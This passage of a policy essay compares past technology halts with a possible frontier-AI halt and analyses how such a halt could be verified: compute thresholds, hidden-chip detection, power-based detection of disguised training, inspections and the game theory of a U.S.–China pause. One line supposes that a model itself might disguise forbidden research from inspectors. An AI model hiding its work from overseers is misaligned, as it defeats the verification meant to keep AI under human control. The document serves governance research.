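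The pause may therefore not have prevented any disaster. It delayed research by several months, but gave biologists time to develop weakened bacteria and graded safety precautions. Given what they knew in 1974, the delay was worthwhile.

A similar halt, on heritable human gene editing, in which changes to an embryo can pass to the child's descendants, has lasted longer. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before researchers had resolved the safety questions, and many countries prohibit it by law. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

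Meanwhile, doctors and companies kept developing the same editing tools for patients' body cells, where the changes are not inherited. British regulators approved the first such treatment in 2023, for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder. So it was possible to halt one use of a technique while another advanced quickly. But He's experiment shows that such a halt may not stop a determined laboratory before it succeeds. The world could tolerate his breach because the edits, unlike a pathogen, could not infect other people.

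Few people have a strong reason to defy this halt, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can test their embryos and choose an unaffected one. Sandberg says bans on human reproductive cloning have held because demand for it is low. He also thinks bans work better on research than on finished technologies, because researchers usually work in the open and want funding and prestige.

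### Two treaties against weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons. It allows work on dangerous microbes for protective or peaceful purposes, so vaccine research and ordinary microbiology could continue. This exemption also makes cheating hard to detect, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, points out that the treaty has no independent inspection body.

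The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. More had warned that conscientious people would comply with relinquishment while others carried on, and in this case he was largely right. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones.

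The convention was probably still worth having. Sandberg thinks the strong taboo against biological weapons has reduced their spread, despite the lack of enforcement. The taboo's effect is hard to separate from that of the weapons' drawbacks, since germs are slow, unpredictable and dangerous to the side that uses them. States are still trying to strengthen the convention. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must cover AI-enabled threats and attacks on agriculture as well as human disease.

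Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because states wanted them much more. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts that in 1939, before anyone had built a bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard urged other physicists to keep their fission results secret, but a French group published anyway. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, also failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, had the more modest aim of keeping additional countries from getting the bomb.

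In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq and Libya ran secret programmes while they were members, though neither produced a weapon. By Maas's count, states undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Alliances explain some of these decisions, since a country that trusts American protection has less need for its own bomb. Countries continued to use nuclear power and nuclear medicine while the spread of weapons was limited.

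*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats this treaty, together with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check compliance, as one of the best precedents for controlling AI. But the treaty has done much less to restrain the countries that already had the bomb. More than 12,000 warheads remain, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). The last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, leaving those weapons without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

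### The chemicals that destroyed ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were useful in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, but they damaged the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Scientists warned of this in 1974 and found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which phased out their production over the following decades. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty.

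Cheating occurred from about 2013, when emissions of one banned CFC rose unexpectedly. Air measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell again within a few years. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and in the 2060s over Antarctica.

Of the cases here, the halt to CFCs has the clearest benefit, largely because substitutes were available. People kept their refrigerators, and some CFC makers could sell the replacements. Many of the first replacements are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments later agreed to reduce those too.

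The Montreal Protocol is also a good answer to the objection that halting AI would leave other risks in place. Saving the ozone layer was worthwhile even though the world remained exposed to nuclear war and carbon dioxide continued to build up in the atmosphere.

### Mirror life

The newest attempt to halt a technology concerns mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and living things use almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it.

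In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Several of them had considered creating such organisms a long-term goal but changed their minds after analysing the risk, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Think Global Health reports that nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal in February 2025. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused.

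The halt on mirror life gives up unusually little. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits in mirror organisms beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. Individual mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell, and the WHO does not want that work to stop. The WHO estimates that scientists are at least a decade away from being able to create mirror life. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when experts raised the alarm.

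The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. It was due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The policy does not restrict most purely computational research or privately funded work, which would take new legislation to stop. Research has continued despite a federal funding ban before. Sandberg notes that after Congress barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos in 1996, private funders and some states paid for stem-cell research instead. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against mirror life, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

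The same American policy shows how a halt can extend to related research. It covers a wide range of experiments that might make pathogens more dangerous, and Huxiu reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy is worded so vaguely that it could prove either too loose or too strict.

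The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that one critic of the case against mirror life, Dr Perrin, wanted the risk analysis to cover in more detail how immune systems might respond and which drugs might work. It is unclear whether anyone still intends to make such an organism. The scientists writing for Think Global Health knew of nobody with that goal, but Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, report that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell.

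Kalra and colleagues think prevention has to come first, because the first successful experiment might already be impossible to contain. They also argue that prevention requires early cooperation with China and other scientific powers. The American policy may make that cooperation harder, since it bars federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern. Nobody has yet been seriously tempted to break the halt. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisers, quoted by BBC Science Focus, concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing.

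### Why some halts held

The table compares the six cases with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) as of late 2026. The entries are judgements, and some could reasonably be a grade higher or lower.

| Technology | Visible activity | Scarce inputs | Military or commercial value | Substitutes | Agreement about the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Low, but scientists worked openly | Few | Uncertain then, large later | Safer experiments | Wide agreement on caution | Held for seven months |
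| Biological weapons | Low | Few | Moderate military value | Other weapons | High | One huge secret breach |
| Nuclear weapons | High when making the fuel | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Very high military value | Protection by an ally | High about use, lower about possession | Nine states have them |
| CFCs | High, through air measurements | Few producers | Moderate commercial value | Good | High after 1985 | Nearly complete phase-out |
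| Heritable gene editing | Low before a birth | Few | Low so far | Embryo testing | Fairly high for now | At least one breach |
| Mirror life | Low | Specialist skill and money | Very low | Chemically made molecules | Fairly high, with dissent | Untested |
| Frontier AI | High for the largest training runs, low for research | Advanced chips | Very high on both counts | Existing and narrow AI, in part | Low | No general halt |

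Judging by these few cases, a halt succeeds only if the technology requires an input that few people can get or if few people badly want it. Controls on nuclear weapons relied on a scarce input. Gene editing and mirror life offered little that people could not get in another way, and the same became true of the chemicals restricted by the Montreal Protocol once companies had developed substitutes. Biological weapons required no scarce input, so the ban on them failed as soon as one powerful government wanted the weapons anyway.

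American controls on encryption in the 1990s had neither advantage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that the government treated cryptography as a military item until 1996. But code is easy to copy, and businesses needed secure communications for online trade, so the controls largely failed. Sandberg similarly finds, from a wider set of cases, that bans can work when the necessary infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. He adds that "None of the bans have been watertight."

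Proof of harm seems to matter less than one might expect. The ozone treaty followed soon after the discovery of the ozone hole, but the scientists in 1974 and 2024 were responding to dangers that nobody had observed. They asked people to give up very little, at least in the short run. A halt that asks people to give up more probably needs stronger evidence or a frightening event.

### How frontier AI compares

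AI scores best on visibility and scarce inputs, because the largest training runs depend on chips that few companies can make. In this respect it is much more like nuclear weapons than biological ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) bases its plan for restraint on this dependence on chips, proposing that governments track chip production and gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres.

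The resemblance to nuclear weapons may not last. *The Closing Window* also proposes restricting research into distributed training, which could let developers spread a training run over many smaller sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that people learn from far less data than today's AI does, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible. Uranium enrichment has also become easier to hide since the 1940s, but no improvement in method removes a bomb's need for fissile material.

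AI is also much easier to copy. Someone who steals the plans for a bomb still has to obtain plutonium, whereas someone who steals a trained model needs only enough chips to run it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks to American nuclear law for a way to control ideas. The "born secret" rule classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons by default. But in Sandberg's account, the general secrets of the bomb got out anyway, and controls on materials, processes and components, backed by political pressure, were what slowed its spread. This suggests that AI methods will be hard to control once they are known.

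The greatest obstacle to halting AI is its value. Maas observes that restraint was easier with earlier technologies that needed long development, promised an uncertain reward and gave developers nothing to sell along the way. AI companies can sell each improvement as they make it. Armed forces want the technology as well. In November 2026, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), nearly 100 countries sought binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks ended with a plan to work towards an accord by 2028 that may not be binding. This shows that the three governments will not give up military AI merely because most other countries ask them to. They might still accept a halt to superintelligence, since a state can want a weapon it controls and still fear a machine that nobody controls.

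According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), AI poses a danger of extinction, as nuclear and biological weapons do, and limiting it would require short-term economic sacrifice, as environmental treaties do. Existing chatbots and specialised systems could replace some of what a halt would forgo, as newer chemicals replaced CFCs, but they are no substitute for a lead over a rival. People also agree much less about the danger of AI than they did about the danger of ozone depletion, as the 2022 forecasting tournament showed.

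No earlier halt had to overcome AI's combination of commercial value, military value and ease of copying. This is a serious objection to optimism about restraint. Maas, who wants people to be slightly more hopeful, accepts that AI lacks many of the features that made restraint possible before. But competition does not always defeat restraint, although people who call AI unstoppable usually claim that it does. Dozens of states had reason to want nuclear weapons, and most went without them.

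The precedents also support a pause over a permanent ban. A pause on frontier training would have to hold only while advanced chips are scarce and large training runs are easy to detect, but a ban would have to hold even after those conditions ended. The technological completion conjecture is another reason to doubt that a permanent ban would last.

Even an AI halt as successful as nuclear non-proliferation might not be enough. AI Impacts points out that the dangers of most past technologies grew with the amount in use, so a few violations did limited harm. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, a pair of gene-edited twins has been born and some CFCs have been produced illegally, but none of this has caused a global catastrophe. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI halt that one developer evaded would fail at its main purpose, though it might still delay the catastrophe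 by some years.

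## How a global halt would be checked and enforced

If one successful violation could be fatal, inspectors have to find nearly every serious attempt, and governments have to stop the ones they find. The most detailed plan for this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with a long commentary. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, published it in November 2025. They call its numbers their best guesses and accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

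The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers and would act only when all its members agreed. A technical body would keep records of chips, set detailed rules and coordinate inspections. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it as its own territory, so MIRI suggests that Taiwan accept the rules and inspections without signing, as it already does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

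MIRI sketches a route by which governments would adopt these measures in stages. The American and Chinese leaders would start with a joint declaration, share some information and pay for research on verification. The two governments would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and warn each other before large training runs. Negotiators would work out the limits while inspectors tested their methods, and only then would the full agreement take effect. Governments would use the halt to work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power, and would build superintelligence once they had solved these problems.

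### The limits on training

A developer trains a model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers carry out. A compute threshold is a size above which training runs are banned or must be monitored.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
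| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴. MIRI set the limit low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and because better methods get more out of the same number of operations every year. Many of the older models are public and can't be recalled, but governments could still stop people from greatly improving them. The technical body could exempt particular uses from the limit. The version MIRI presented at a 2026 conference keeps the main limits.

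A second rule would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, in one place or linked together, to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and people in this field express the power of other chips in "H100-equivalents". Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

How much could someone do with the 16 chips that the draft leaves alone? An H100 can carry out at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at the precision the draft uses as its standard. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40 per cent of that speed:

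16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

There are about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, so the cluster does about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year and would need five years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴. But it would pass 10²², where monitoring is supposed to start, in about 18 days, and it could do 10²³ FLOP of forbidden further training on an older model in six months. MIRI's own calculation gives shorter times, about a week to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴, because it assumes that the chips run at 50 per cent of peak speed and use less precise arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast.

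The chip rule therefore makes it slow to train a forbidden model from scratch on undeclared hardware. It protects much less against someone improving an existing model.

### Registering old chips and following new ones

Under the MIRI draft, owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Large data centres would stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them over a network, much as cloud customers do now. Each government would have 120 days to register the location, type and connections of every cluster above the limit, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

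An appendix to the draft has a slower timetable. Governments would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth and those above 100 by the hundredth, but would have two years to reach the smallest. So MIRI itself seems to doubt that a cooperative government could fully meet the 120-day deadline.

New chips are easier to track because they depend on a few companies. ASML makes the printing machines, three firms make the special memory, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all the most advanced processors. Monitors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement. China's emerging chip industry complicates this, but MIRI still thinks monitoring production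 is quite feasible. Existing chips are harder to track, and MIRI estimates that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

### Finding the chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. They distinguished three tasks: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. For each task, they looked for the cluster size below which the available methods stop working.

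There is no obvious point at which control of monitored chips would fail, because inspectors know where they are and, if every other method fails, can cut the power to the whole building. The same is true at present of newly made chips, since governments could stop production altogether at the handful of plants that matter. The search for hidden chips does have a point of failure, because smaller clusters are harder to tell apart from other things. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips decides whether a halt is enforceable. If the search fails, inspectors see only the chips that governments and companies choose to show them.

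A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers that normally serve much bigger buildings, so it looks odd from above. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel. In one researcher's test, a program for detecting data centres in satellite images found all of those above 10 megawatts and none of the smaller ones.

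The table combines these findings with the calculation for 16 chips, at the same 40 per cent of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 × 10²³ | 5 years | Nothing, and the owner need not declare it |
| 100 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 10 months | Something the size of a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1 month | A building with ordinary commercial cooling |
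| 10,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 3 days | Unusual cooling equipment, visible to satellites |
| 100,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 7 hours | A very large site that is difficult to hide |

All this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. Electricity records help only a little, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power around the clock, and foreign inspectors would need the local utility to cooperate.

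Sales records are more useful. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch has matched just 15 per cent of the chips to particular buildings, though it was looking only for the largest sites.

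The figure of 10,000 rests on the one satellite study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller clusters, but they would have good reason to keep that secret.

A government that wants to comply has far better ways than satellites to find chips within its own borders. It can require owners to declare their chips, check dealers' records, pay people to hand chips over and send police to search. MIRI relies on these methods for clusters of a few dozen or a few hundred chips. They may well work against a company or a criminal gang, but they don't help other countries find chips that the government itself is hiding.

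Then the other side has to depend largely on spies and whistleblowers, who are also less likely to expose a small project. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is 87 per cent if 200 people know, but 18 per cent if only 20 do. These numbers are invented, and a government that picks loyal staff would lower the chance of a report. MIRI proposes protecting whistleblowers from retaliation and offering asylum to them and their families, which would raise it.

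### How large a run has to be caught

About 80 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed can complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP within a year. No known method of outside surveillance can reliably find 80 chips, so satellites and similar tools can't enforce MIRI's limit against a determined government.

Other proposals would permit larger runs. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* forbid only runs above 10²⁷. A violator would need about 800 H100s to reach 10²⁵ FLOP within a year and about 80,000 to reach 10²⁷. Outsiders would probably notice 80,000 of these chips but miss 800.

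The danger depends on the smallest training run that could produce a dangerous model, wherever the legal limit is set, so a higher limit is not necessarily better. If that run takes 10²⁷ FLOP, MIRI's low limit provides a wide safety margin. Someone who secretly trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP breaks the treaty but ends up with roughly the equivalent of a model anyone could download in 2025, so a few small violations do little harm. If 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to be dangerous, a higher limit would only make the dangerous run legal.

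In *Is a pause enforceable?*, the forum post announcing their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten think a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or a higher number if the violator is good at hiding. This is a reasonable summary if one adds a time limit, because a violator can do the same run on fewer chips by taking longer. Using 10,000 chips for one year or 2,000 for five gives about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nobody knows whether the smallest dangerous run is larger or smaller than that, and it shrinks as methods improve.

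### Why running models are harder to check than idle chips

An inspector can easily confirm that a data centre is off, because it draws almost no power, gives off no heat and sends no data. But most proposals would let people keep using today's chatbots. The data centres running them would be hot and busy all day, and the inspector would have to work out what the chips were doing. A comment on *Is a pause enforceable?* raises this as a problem for advocates who want to stop research but leave existing models running.

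The permitted use is inference, which means running a finished model to get answers. When thousands of chips train a model together, they exchange enormous amounts of data, so inspectors could fit connections between them that are fast enough for inference but too slow for large-scale training. Training also tends to have a rhythm, because all the chips calculate, swap results and start again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can detect this rhythm when an operator hides training within a declared inference workload. Over a long run, the method caught most of the disguised training within a day. It held up against many attempts at concealment, but one kind weakened it.

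Inspectors could also choose some of an operator's declared work, rerun it and compare the results. If these methods cannot give enough assurance, the MIRI draft requires the operator to switch the chips off and lets inspectors check that they stay off.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examined several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions and found that governments could verify some of them with existing hardware. Verifying rules on how data centres develop and use AI would require heavy investment, but they think it could be possible within a few years. One of their schemes would put simple, single-purpose monitoring devices into data centres and build a special data centre, checked by both sides, that could analyse sensitive records without revealing them to either. They were much less hopeful about verifying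 detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, because few armies would let a rival inspect them.

Inspectors, cameras, sales records and power switches are ready today, but chips that can accurately report their own use are still to be developed. MIRI cites an estimate of two to five years to develop ones that would resist tampering by a capable government, and companies would then have to make new chips or modify the old ones. Until then, MIRI expects inspectors will need continuous physical access. Nobody has tried the whole system against a government determined to cheat.

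Even if inspectors could perfectly distinguish training from inference, a capable model could still do forbidden research during inference. It could suggest a better training method, write the code and plan the experiment, and on a power meter this would look like any other use. Inspectors would have to examine what people ask the model and what it answers, which is far more intrusive, and users or the model itself might disguise the work. In 2025 MIRI thought that existing models were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter much. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published in June 2026 by one of the same researchers, predicts that AI systems will be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. MIRI argues for halting early largely because the models people keep would then be less able to do such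 research.

A full shutdown would avoid the problem for any chips the inspectors know about. MIRI thinks that if governments also dismantled the chips and the factories, a country that broke the agreement might need ten years or more to rebuild them. MIRI still prefers to leave the chips running, because a country that can keep its useful AI has more reason to join.

### Restricting research

If governments limited only the size of training runs, AI would keep improving through better methods. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research into faster AI chips and into training spread over many unmonitored sites. The technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which only to monitor. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal unless it also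 made AI more capable in general.

Restrictions on AI research are the hardest part of a halt to check. A study described in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. MIRI's proposed chip rule would let anyone keep the equivalent of 16 without declaring them.

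Monitoring large clusters would partly limit secret research. An idea that works on eight chips often fails on eight thousand, so researchers have to test it at a larger scale, and most large clusters would be monitored. Inspectors could review the code of every substantial training run on those clusters and refuse any that used an unfamiliar method. Under the MIRI draft, they would check the code against a list of approved techniques. Researchers could still have ideas in secret, but they would need a secret data centre to make much use of them.

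The number of people involved is also small. The same paper estimates that at most tens of thousands do research relevant to frontier AI, though far more have some relevant skills. Governments could interview these researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in their former employers' offices, much as American regulators have stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Most researchers would presumably stop if the work became a crime. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* guesses that total effort might fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the guess speculative. The guess assumes that people expect to be caught. It also counts only human effort, so it leaves out any research done by copied AI models, which the threat of prison would not deter.

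The paper lists 28 ways of checking a research ban. Governments could begin some almost immediately, including interviews, ordinary intelligence work, signed statements from several employees of each company, and rewards for whistleblowers. The American financial regulator has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010 under a similar scheme. Other methods need much more work. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would have to know that nobody had fooled it or hidden code from it. Chips that run only approved models are even less certain to work. The nearest precedent, software meant to prevent people from copying films and music, has a poor record.

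*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes secret data centres as the greatest difficulty. A secret project now needs chips and rare human experts, who could reveal it, but once AI can do the research, the project will need only the chips. This makes Koopmanschap and Barten's problem worse, because research needs much less hardware than a large training run. A government might be confident that its rival was not secretly training a giant model, yet not know whether a few dozen chips were being used for research that would make the next one cheaper to train.

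### Inspections, penalties and force

Suppose the United States suspects a hidden data centre in China. Under the MIRI draft, it could demand an explanation, which China would have to give within five days. It could then request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of an undeclared site. Once the Executive Council approved the request, China would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

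But the council acts by consensus, and China is on it. Under MIRI's rule, either China or the United States, the two countries most likely to build superintelligence, could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives governments no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though no member has ever asked for one. MIRI partly makes up for the veto by having the United States and China run their own intelligence operations, with access to everything the technical body learns. A refusal would also be informative. Still, giving the chief suspects a veto is strange, and a serious treaty would probably need a different rule.

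If the council found a violation, it could impose extra monitoring, call for sanctions or order the country to give up chips. Stronger measures, which MIRI calls Protective Actions, include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. A member with credible evidence could take these actions alone, and the council would review them afterwards. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was doing and when it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Countries that never joined, or that left, would face the same threat. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

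MIRI mentions the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that governments will sometimes use force to hold back a technology. MIRI cautions that a precedent shows only that a measure is possible, not that it will work. It also discusses North Korea, which kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

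These penalties would probably be effective against a small or mid-sized country that buys its chips abroad, but they are much less credible against the United States or China. Each would presumably block a finding against itself, and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that a halt is partly meant to avoid. A promise not to retaliate could not be relied on once an attack had begun. Between the two main parties, the real penalty for cheating is that the other side stops complying too, which deters a government that believes everyone would lose the resulting race but not one that thinks it would win.

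Force would also have to be used before a finished model was copied to another site, because bombing the data centre would not destroy the copy. The time available depends largely on the size of the training run. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, before the five-day deadline for an explanation had passed. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP, even 100,000 H100s would need almost ten months, and governments that noticed early would have time to inspect, threaten and negotiate before considering an attack.

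## Whether rival powers would agree to stop

Each government has a reason to hesitate before agreeing to stop developing advanced AI, because a rival that continues may gain a decisive advantage. How much this fear affects its decision depends largely on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is.

### When stopping is the better choice

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to stop or to build superintelligence. If both stop, each gets 0. If one builds superintelligence first and controls it, that country gets 10 and its rival gets −10. If there is a catastrophe, each gets −100. If both build, each is equally likely to come first. These numbers are invented, but varying them shows what the decision depends on.

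Let r be the chance that building causes a catastrophe. A country that builds alone can expect 10(1 − r) − 100r, and the rival that stopped can expect −10(1 − r) − 100r. If both build, the possible gain from coming first and the possible loss from coming second cancel out, so each can expect −100r. If r is 5 per cent, the payoffs are as follows, with the American one first in each pair.

| Risk of 5% | China stops | China builds |
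|---|---|---|
| United States stops | 0, 0 | −14.5, 4.5 |
| United States builds | 4.5, −14.5 | −5, −5 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets more by building, and the same is true for China. Both therefore build and get −5, although both would have preferred 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would gain by cheating even if it were sure the other would comply, so a promise to stop is worth little unless the other side can detect and punish a breach.

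With a risk of 20 per cent, the incentives change.

| Risk of 20% | China stops | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| United States stops | 0, 0 | −28, −12 |
| United States builds | −12, −28 | −20, −20 |

Building alone is now worse than stopping together, because the builder would be risking its own survival. But if China builds anyway, the United States still does better by joining the race, since it might come first. This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to stop as long as the other does. Each government would stop without the threat of punishment if it were fairly confident that its rival would stop too.

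On these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game at a risk of about 9 per cent. Above that level, a government should stop if it thinks the chance that its rival will stop is greater than

(1 − r)/(10r).

A government that fears superintelligence more can agree to stop with less trust in its rival. It needs 90 per cent confidence in its rival if the risk is 10 per cent, 40 per cent if the risk is 20 per cent, and only 10 per cent if the risk is 50 per cent.

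The value of coming first also matters. If leading were worth 50 instead of 10, and falling behind meant a loss of 50, the prisoner's dilemma would persist up to a risk of 33 per cent. If a government expects to lose control of any superintelligence, including its own, it has almost nothing to gain by leading, and even a small risk is enough reason to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares believe this is the real situation, but both governments would have to agree. If China puts the risk at 20 per cent and the United States at 5, the United States builds, and China, expecting this, builds too.

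Racing may also make a catastrophe more likely, because hurried developers take less care. If the risk were 20 per cent with one country building and more than 28 per cent with both, each country should stop even if the other carried on. This is the strongest argument for stopping alone, but it requires a country to believe that its own participation greatly increases the danger.

A country that expects to win may not want a halt. If the United States had an 80 per cent chance of coming first and the risk were 5 per cent, it could expect 0.7 from a race and 0 from a joint halt. It would refuse the halt even if inspectors could detect every violation, unless it thought the risk was above about 5.7 per cent. China could expect −10.7 from the same race and would have much more to gain from stopping, unless it feared that the halt would make an American lead permanent.

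Because governments decide repeatedly whether to keep to a halt, each can deter the other from breaking it by threatening to resume development. This can work even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as each side can see what the other is doing.

### Who does the pausing

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of pause. In the simplest, a developer that is ahead of its competitors uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This requires no treaty, regulator or inspector. It also ends by itself when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become a permanent ban.

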